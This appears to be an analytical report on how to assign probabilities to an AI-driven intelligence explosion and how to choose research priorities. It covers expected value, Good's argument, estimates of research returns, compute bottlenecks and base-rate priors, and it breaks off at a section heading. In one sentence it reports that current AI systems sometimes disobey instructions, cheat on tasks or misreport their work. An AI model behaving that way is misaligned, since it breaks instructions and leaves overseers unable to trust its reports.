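# Credence and research priorities for AI scenarios that cannot be tested directly

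## The two questions: what to believe and what to work on

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress would happen in months or less. This has never happened, but computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s. By 2026 the leading AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research, so people who choose research topics professionally now have to decide what to do about the possibility.

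A researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is about 30 per cent likely has two years of funding and is choosing between two projects. She could draw up plans for governments to use if an explosion began, or she could work on making present-day AI systems more reliable, which would be useful whether or not one ever happened. She has to ask how probable the scenario is and how much good her work on it would do. It is easy to confuse these questions. People may conclude that there is no point working on the scenario because it probably won't happen, or that the scenario is likely because it would be a catastrophe.

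Her 30 per cent is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, measured from 0 to 1. To be consistent, she must give 0.7 to the claim that no explosion happens, and at most 0.3 to any narrower claim that entails one, such as the claim that an explosion starts in a particular company. Someone with different evidence or starting assumptions may hold a different credence without either of them having made a mistake in arithmetic.

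To get from a credence to a choice she needs expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the government plans would do 100 units of good if an explosion came and none otherwise, while the reliability work would do 20 units in either case. The plans have an expected value of 30 and the reliability work 20, so she should write the plans, for an event that she expects not to happen. Now suppose several strong teams are already writing such plans, and hers would add only 50 units. The expected value falls to 15 and she should switch to reliability, although her credence has not moved. A colleague with a credence of 0.6, whose skills would add only 30 units to the planning, gets 18 and should also work on reliability. He believes in the scenario twice as strongly as she does and has less reason to work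 on it. (The same arithmetic yields a break-even credence, the point at which two projects tie.)

The stakes should not change her credence, because an explosion would be no more likely if the plans were worth 1,000 units instead of 100. Some projects, however, might change the probability, for instance by persuading companies to slow down. She then needs two credences, one for the world with her project and one for the world without it, but she still has to estimate both from evidence about the world and not from how much she would mind an explosion.

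Informed people do keep the two questions separate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow from it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are weak evidence about the field at large, and automating research is a broader worry than an explosion. Still, the interviewees agreed more widely that the subject was serious than they did about what would happen.

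### What "hard to test" means

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days can check those forecasts by counting how many of the days were wet. The researcher cannot check her credence of 0.3 this way, because the shift from AI research done mainly by people to AI research done mainly by machines will happen at most once, and her estimate does not belong to a series of similar forecasts.

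Even the outcome would give her only weak evidence about whether 0.3 had been a reasonable number. The statistician I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, judged it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century and set off such an explosion (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965), but this did not happen. If he meant a credence of 0.6, he gave a probability of 0.4 to the actual outcome, while a sceptic who put the machine's chances at 0.1 gave that outcome 0.9. After thirty-five years, the evidence would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 2.25.

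The conditions for an intelligence explosion also do not exist yet. No laboratory has a fully automated AI research programme to observe, and the available data come from years in which people did the research while the supply of computing power grew quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that economists have checked the relevant growth models against rates of a few per cent a year, far below those of an explosion. They also judge that AI has not yet raised productivity in AI research enough to start one, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

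For these AI scenarios, the decisive observation might come too late to use, whereas a cosmologist unsure about the distant future of the universe loses nothing by leaving the question open. Chan and colleagues stress that laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to build, and warn that once an intelligence explosion begins "the window for action may close". Outsiders might not see it begin, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that bigger jumps in capability from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise calls for policy and technical guardrails in advance.

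This last consideration matters more if the event would be abrupt. Chan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would leave more time to respond. A short window is a reason to start work early, if the work is worth doing, but not a reason to consider the scenario more likely.

"Hard to test" here means that the event happens at most once, its conditions don't exist yet, and waiting to see what happens may leave no time to act. Evidence is still relevant. Although nobody can run the whole process and observe the result, anyone with access can measure how much AI research AI systems now do and how much faster the research goes as a result.

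### The feedback loop from Good to the present

The expectation that machines would quickly overtake people is older than Good's paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". Good contributed a mechanism, and in an earlier essay (Good, 1962) he imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and spending more on it until it had that of a human baby, or somewhat better. Its makers would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an explosion in science to follow.

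The 1965 version is shorter and more general. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. As Ord notes, the argument leaves unstated that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and each being better at design than the one before.

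Good also kept the researcher's two questions apart. Early in the paper he discussed what the machine would be worth, and he gave his opinion of how likely it was only in the conclusions. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He remarked that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might equally make the human race redundant. He then considered what chance of success would justify the money people might invest.

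The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in the argument. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be, how long the design will take, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 per cent better, the one after that 5 per cent better again, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued for ever, the machines would end up only about a fifth better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out Good's sentence for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, an explosion may not follow, either because ideas become harder to find or because some input that AI cannot replace limits progress.

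Recent accounts describe a workforce of AI researchers instead of Good's single brilliant machine. Chan and colleagues describe better AI systems as equivalent to more, faster and more skilled researchers, who then build still better AI systems. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by leading companies. To get this range, they divide the amount of text the computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task that would take a human researcher a day. The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems, so it may be too high.

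Such loops are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI might be different because of how much of the work on its successors it does itself. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which they report, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, and by August carried out 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. The same systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done.

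The loop can run through software or hardware. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a new chip requires factories that take years to build. Most of the discussion therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code without needing more or better chips. Several things can slow it. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, models need data to learn from, and long training runs take months. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Economists summarize part of the balance between the loop and these obstacles in a single quantity, the returns to research effort, or r, which compares growth in software quality with growth in research input. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

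### Which event the credence is about

None of this helps the researcher until she specifies the event to which she assigns a credence of 0.3, because the literature uses "intelligence explosion" for several different events. The oldest definitions are based on the result. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a weaker definition in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, requiring only that AI systems become able to design and build more capable ones, that progress speeds up, and that capabilities rise rapidly.

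Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for something much stronger, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They distinguish it from three weaker conditions that people often confuse with it. The first is a feedback loop, which exists whenever a system's output returns as its input, as happens with most technologies. The second is automatable AI research, which means that AI can match human researchers' improvements on its own at equal cost. The third, which their paper mainly studies, is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

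The two 2026 definitions differ greatly. If capabilities went to infinity by some date, any number of years' progress would fit into a month shortly before that date, so the event that Cunningham and colleagues define would also satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition. But an event can satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition without satisfying Cunningham and colleagues'. Ord describes growth in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Decades of progress would eventually fit into weeks, but capabilities would still be finite on every date. He also shows that growth to infinity requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero, which no physical process can do for long. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Researchers use such models because they fit a stretch of the curve well, and expect some limit to take over before capabilities reach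 infinity.

A researcher who read the stricter definition literally could therefore have a credence near zero and still think it quite likely that the next decade's worth of AI progress will happen in a single year. If she reported only that credence, her colleagues would badly misunderstand her view.

Even within the pace definition, the same evidence can give different probabilities depending on the threshold. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

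It is also somewhat unclear what has to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In their models, the narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones doing so. Ord observes that many recent models track the cost of running AI systems, so in those models the quantity of AI labour explodes, not strictly its intelligence.

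From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition suits the researcher's purposes because it is about speed, and her plans for governments would be valuable if events outran the normal pace of policymaking. A minister with six months to act would be in the same position whether or not the curve has a vertical asymptote. The definition is somewhat vague, and Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test for the event remains to be worked out. Comparing her 0.3 with another person's figure therefore requires knowing how many years of progress each has in mind, in how many months, and by what date.

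## Estimating a probability from a model of the feedback loop

One way to arrive at a credence such as the researcher's 0.3 is to write the feedback loop as an equation, estimate its quantities from data, and work out when progress would speed up by itself. Most attempts adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research produces economic growth. The model has few parts, and people who disagree about the intelligence explosion often disagree about one of them.

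### The threshold at r = 1

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example the amount of work that a fixed stock of chips can do with the best current algorithms. Let E stand for research effort, which for now means the number of people trying to improve the software. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the speed of improvement is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements are to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per year:

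growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software gets better. If both exponents are 1, a laboratory has to double its staff each time its software becomes twice as good to keep the same percentage growth. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

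Automation makes E depend on A. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E equals some constant k times A. Substituting kA for E, and writing c for k^λ, gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Better software now adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, but it also leaves them harder problems, which lowers it. The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

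Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need only a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more. In the long run,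 r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

(Readers who go to the literature should know that Ord derives the same threshold but uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. His r exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, but in general the two numbers differ.)

How fast progress would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, and progress in their example is ten times faster after about 17 months.

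The λ in this calculation is oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord, like Jones, takes λ to be at most 1 because people working in parallel get in each other's way. If we keep r the same but set λ to 1, β becomes about 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. That is still an explosion, though a slower one. Both cases have the same r, so we could not distinguish them by estimating r alone.

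Software could also improve very quickly for a year even if r is below 1. When AI takes over research completely, the workforce might suddenly grow by a large factor, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time of software could fall from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for an intelligence explosion in their sense, but a single large increase in the workforce could apparently produce something close to an explosion without such acceleration.

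### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

r also describes research by people, so it can be estimated before anyone can observe a fully automated laboratory. If software doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r this way from the historical record. Their approach assumes that λ and β would be the same for automated researchers as for human ones.

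They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly algorithms have become more efficient in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. They measured input by counting the papers published in each field, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, but that field matters most because language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers.

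Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Forethought summarizes, had produced similar estimates. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Computer chess, at 0.8, was the only field below the threshold.

Paper counts are a crude measure of research, and they leave out the computing power that researchers use. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its annual spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year (1.3 in natural-log units), and its staff grew 2.3-fold (0.85). The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold (1.1).

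To combine staff and computing into one input, they weighted each by its share of research spending. This relies on a standard result in economics that, in a competitive market, if an input makes up half of a firm's spending, using 1 per cent more of it raises output by half a per cent. They guessed that computing accounted for between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending and settled on 67. Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 for computing plus 0.33 × 0.85 for staff, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

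This estimate of 0.96 is already slightly below 1, although the same kind of software gave 1.9 when papers were the input. The estimate depends on a guess about spending and assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, so its small difference from 1 means little. The difference from 1.9 is more meaningful because it comes from a choice about what to count as research input.

### The compute bottleneck

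All these estimates of r describe what happens when every research input grows. In a software-driven explosion, automated researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so each has less computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill correct for this with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas, in which research effort depends on computing power K and labour L:

E = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

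The exponents are the spending shares from before, rounded. In this formula more labour always helps, but with K fixed, doubling research effort takes eight times as many researchers. If L grows in proportion to A, E grows as the cube root of A, and the condition for acceleration changes from λ/β > 1 to (1/3) × λ/β > 1, which amounts to multiplying r by a third.

The central estimates for computer vision and language models fall to about 0.4 and 0.6, and the company-based estimate falls to about 0.3. None is near the threshold any more. A little probability remains above it, because the interval for language models still reaches 1.07, down from 3.21. So the same data make an explosion look likely if researchers can manage without more computing power, and unlikely if they need it as much as their budgets suggest.

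Cobb-Douglas is a middle case. If every idea needs a large experiment, a laboratory with enough chips for a hundred experiments a week gains almost nothing from its millionth researcher. Research effort then depends only on K, and there is no explosion however high r is. But perhaps a million researchers could work out in advance which hundred experiments are worth running, or find improvements that need no experiment, in which case a third is too harsh a correction. The spending shares come from laboratories that could buy more of both inputs, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one input grew a thousandfold and the other stayed fixed.

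Direct evidence is scarce. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power from what companies did as relative prices changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, against 10 per cent for final training runs. This shows that researchers use a lot of computing power when they have it, but not that they need it.

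Forethought is more optimistic, because better algorithms have historically let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Whether this helps depends on how large the experiments need to be. Suppose an algorithm halves the compute needed for all training. If a test model of the same small size remains informative, the laboratory can run twice as many tests. But if the test model has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest model, and the laboratory uses the saved compute to train a largest model twice as big, the tests grow too and their number stays the same.

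The central question about compute is whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is not, so a small test would have undervalued it. But in some cases researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and automated researchers could look for better methods of extrapolation.

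Assuming a fixed stock of chips is also a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues model another loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This could ease the bottleneck, although they expect such loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Errors in the data and the model

Ho and Whitfill severely criticize their own estimates. A count of papers on language leaves out work in other fields that improved language models. The transformer, for instance, uses a technique called residual connections, which owes much to research on computer vision. Counting all vision papers as well would include too much, because most of them contributed nothing to language models. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs also leaves out relevant work, namely the academic research that the company drew on. If research effort grew more slowly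 outside the companies than inside them, total input grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true r is higher.

The data on output are no better. Ho and Whitfill had an average rate of improvement but no detailed year-by-year record of software quality, so they had to assume steady progress. Progress may have sped up, though, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

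Chan and colleagues describe another source of error that pushes estimates of r upwards. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some apparent software improvements may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with chips fixed than the record suggests. This overlaps with the compute correction, so applying both in full might count the same problem twice. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and further training on particular skills, and this pushes the estimates of r downwards.

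The published estimates of r also mostly use the cost of training a system, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained one. Cheaper training lets a company build a more capable system for the same money. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could easily be worth more, since many mediocre researchers may never find what one exceptional researcher would. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, would achieve little. But they warn that measuring intelligence instead of efficiency might also lower r, because intelligence may have grown much more slowly.

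Finally, the Jones model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what additional researchers can contribute. This version avoids that prediction, but Ho and Whitfill note that its quantities are harder to estimate. These errors run in both directions, and the size of most of them is unknown, so the true uncertainty about r must be wider than the published intervals, which are already wide.

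### Data, stubborn tasks and waiting time

The basic equation also leaves out three other obstacles that Chan and colleagues review, and for these the evidence is thinner still.

The supply of internet text that AI systems learn from is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this limit by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster, but it suits biology poorly, because real experiments may be slow, expensive and hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report an unresolved disagreement about how much past progress came from data. One analyst argues that most apparent progress in algorithms was really progress in data, while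 other researchers conclude that most of it let models learn more from the same data.

Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess, because nobody has a list of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts whose costs add up. If each part accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other part. They expect progress to come in such "growth spurts", partly because AI helps most where people can check results easily. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research sets off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The model shows that an explosion is possible even if some tasks resist automation, but those tasks could still prevent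 one.

The third obstacle is waiting time. A large training run can take three months or more, and the improved model cannot start work until it ends. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently, but there is no direct evidence of how much time this can save. By Ord's argument about the time between generations, a minimum wait rules out growth to infinity, but it still allows an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it if each round brings a large enough improvement.

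### Models of partly automated research

The threshold r > 1 applies after AI has taken over all AI research. Two models from 2026 cover the period when people still do part of the work, for which it is easier to check whether the loop is strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three effects: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1 per cent, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1 per cent, and how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three exceeds 1. They use a value of 1 for the first effect, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use about 6.5 for the second, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They have almost no data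 on the third, so they calculate the value that would bring the product to 1, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, each additional point on the index would make research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and it describes the tasks people do, which are only part of research. Both are reasons to think the true figure is below 9 per cent.

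This is fairly good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over those months, but poor evidence about the most recent ones. If AI had brought no benefit during the first seven points and the whole fourfold gain during the last nine, the recent figure would be about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the benefit per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which at least shows that the company expects AI labour to be worth paying for.

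The other model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two kinds of progress that A combines. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding automated labour. The slower kind of progress determines the overall pace, so each needs returns above 1.

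Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth of AI efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithmic units, from four pooled estimates) by the growth of laboratory staff (0.86). The capability estimate starts from measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The length of task that the best models complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. If real research has the same mixture of short and long tasks as METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, which gives capability returns of 3.45. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, both include values at which the feedback loop would fail.

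When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. The ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The paper says explicitly that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, which is a reason not to adopt it as a credence. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of about ten.

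The model also sets no limit on computing power for experiments or training, and its measure of research input includes only people. If we divide the same efficiency growth by the 1.15 that Ho and Whitfill's method gives for staff and computing together, the returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. The 49 per cent therefore belongs with the estimates that assume computing power is not a bottleneck. However, the model is less demanding than the others in one respect, because an explosion can happen even though AI never completely automates research, if the part that needs people shrinks fast enough.

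### From the models to a credence

To get a credence from all this, the researcher has to put probabilities on the steps. The numbers that follow are invented. She thinks it 70 per cent likely that AI will fully automate AI research within the period she cares about. If it does, and computing power does not limit research, she gives a probability of 0.8 that r exceeds 1. If computing power does limit research, she gives 0.1 that r exceeds 1 after the correction. (The last figure is not far from the evidence. With a correction of one third, the uncorrected r would have to be above 3, and the interval for language models leaves only a little more than 5 per cent there.)

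If she considers the two models equally likely, the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration is 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 32 per cent. If she puts 80 per cent of the weight on the compute-limited model, the chance falls to 0.7 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 17 per cent.

| Weight on the compute-limited model | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 32% |
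| 80% | 17% |
| 100% | 7% |

Her other inputs matter less than the weight she gives each model. With equal weights, lowering the chance of full automation from 70 to 50 per cent reduces the result to about 23 per cent, and raising it to 90 increases the result to about 41. Changing her 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than four points. But moving from no weight on the compute-limited model to full weight lowers the result from 56 per cent to 7. Her original credence of 0.3 is equivalent to a weight of about 53 per cent on that model. Two people who agree about every published estimate of r can therefore reach final credences that differ several-fold because they disagree about whether small experiments are informative.

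Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. An AI system good enough to do all AI research might also be unusually good at choosing experiments, so a compute bottleneck may be less likely in a world with such systems than it seems in today's laboratories, and she should estimate its probability for that world. The calculation also leaves out an explosion without full automation, which Tadepalli's model allows, and one that comes partly from better chips. Her 32 per cent could therefore be too low.

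Her estimate of 32 per cent could also be too high, because a self-sustaining acceleration might be slow. If she defines an explosion as more than three years of progress in less than one year, the 60 per cent from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* lowers her estimate to about 19 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is right, but both may be wrong.

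## Estimating a probability without a trusted model

If the researcher trusts neither version of the feedback-loop model, she still needs a credence. She can look at how often comparable things have happened, break the scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities, discount a model by the chance that it is wrong, or find out what other people believe. The arithmetic is easy in every case, but the numbers that go into it are hard to estimate.

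### Base rates and comparison classes

A base rate is how often events of a chosen kind have happened in the past, and it can serve as a starting credence. An intelligence explosion has never happened, so its own base rate is zero. But a credence of zero would be absurd, because the same reasoning would rule out anything happening for the first time.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It applies to a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, when we start with no opinion about that chance. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

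Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Such programs could do AI research, so the probability of AGI bears on the probability of an intelligence explosion, though the two are different events. Davidson counted each year since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched the field of AI, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore about 20 per cent.

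Davidson calculated this in order to reject it. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and 91 per cent within ten. If a trial lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would have been 99 per cent, even though changing the trial length changes nothing about AI. Laplace's rule starts from complete ignorance, so it leaves out even the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

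Davidson's remedy keeps the rule but lets the user choose the probability that the first trial succeeds. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. (The full version also lets the user set how quickly failures lower the probability, but this matters much less.) With N at 300, the 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent. The long failure to build AGI is therefore strong evidence against an expectation of quick success but weak evidence against an expectation that the work would take centuries. Davidson concludes that anyone whose figure for 2036 is well below 5 per cent must mostly be relying on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

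The estimate now depends almost entirely on N, which has to come from a comparison class, meaning a set of past events that resemble the one in question. Davidson uses some invented figures to show how much N can vary between classes. If researchers solve a quarter of hard problems in computer science within twenty years, N should be about 60. If fewer than one invention a century automates as much work as AGI would, N should be above 100. For one class he collected historical data on eleven technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, and their median completion time was 75 years. He settled on a range for N of 100 to 1,000, though he called all his arguments for it fairly weak. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 9 per cent if N is 100 and 1 per cent if N is 1,000.

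The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. Davidson's central figure was 4 per cent when he measured trials in years, 8 per cent when he used growth in the total work of AI researchers, and 15 per cent when he used growth in computing power. The last two figures were higher because both quantities were growing fast enough to produce many trials before 2036. He then combined several versions, setting the weights by intuition and reserving 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. The result was 8 per cent, and other choices he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

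A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI and that nobody could give one a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials are only a device, and that the same results follow from a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, even if research doesn't come in separate attempts. That seems mathematically right, but it doesn't make N any easier to choose.

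The choice of reference class is even more damaging for the explosion itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, despite concerted effort and hundreds of billions of dollars. Applied to those sixty years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/62 chance of an explosion next year, or under 2 per cent. But in nearly all of those years people did almost all the AI research, so the loop that Good described was not running. If the researcher counts only years in which AI systems did a substantial part of the work, she has perhaps one year without an explosion, and the same rule gives 1/3. Neither number is credible. The sixty years are fair evidence that machines capable of such research are hard to build, but almost no evidence about what would happen once somebody built them.

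The best defence is Davidson's, which is to try several reference classes and see whether they roughly agree. His estimate deliberately leaves out all evidence of how capable AI systems have become, and he offers it as a starting point to be revised. Anyone who adopted his 8 per cent unchanged in 2026 would be ignoring most of the relevant evidence.

### Multiplying the steps

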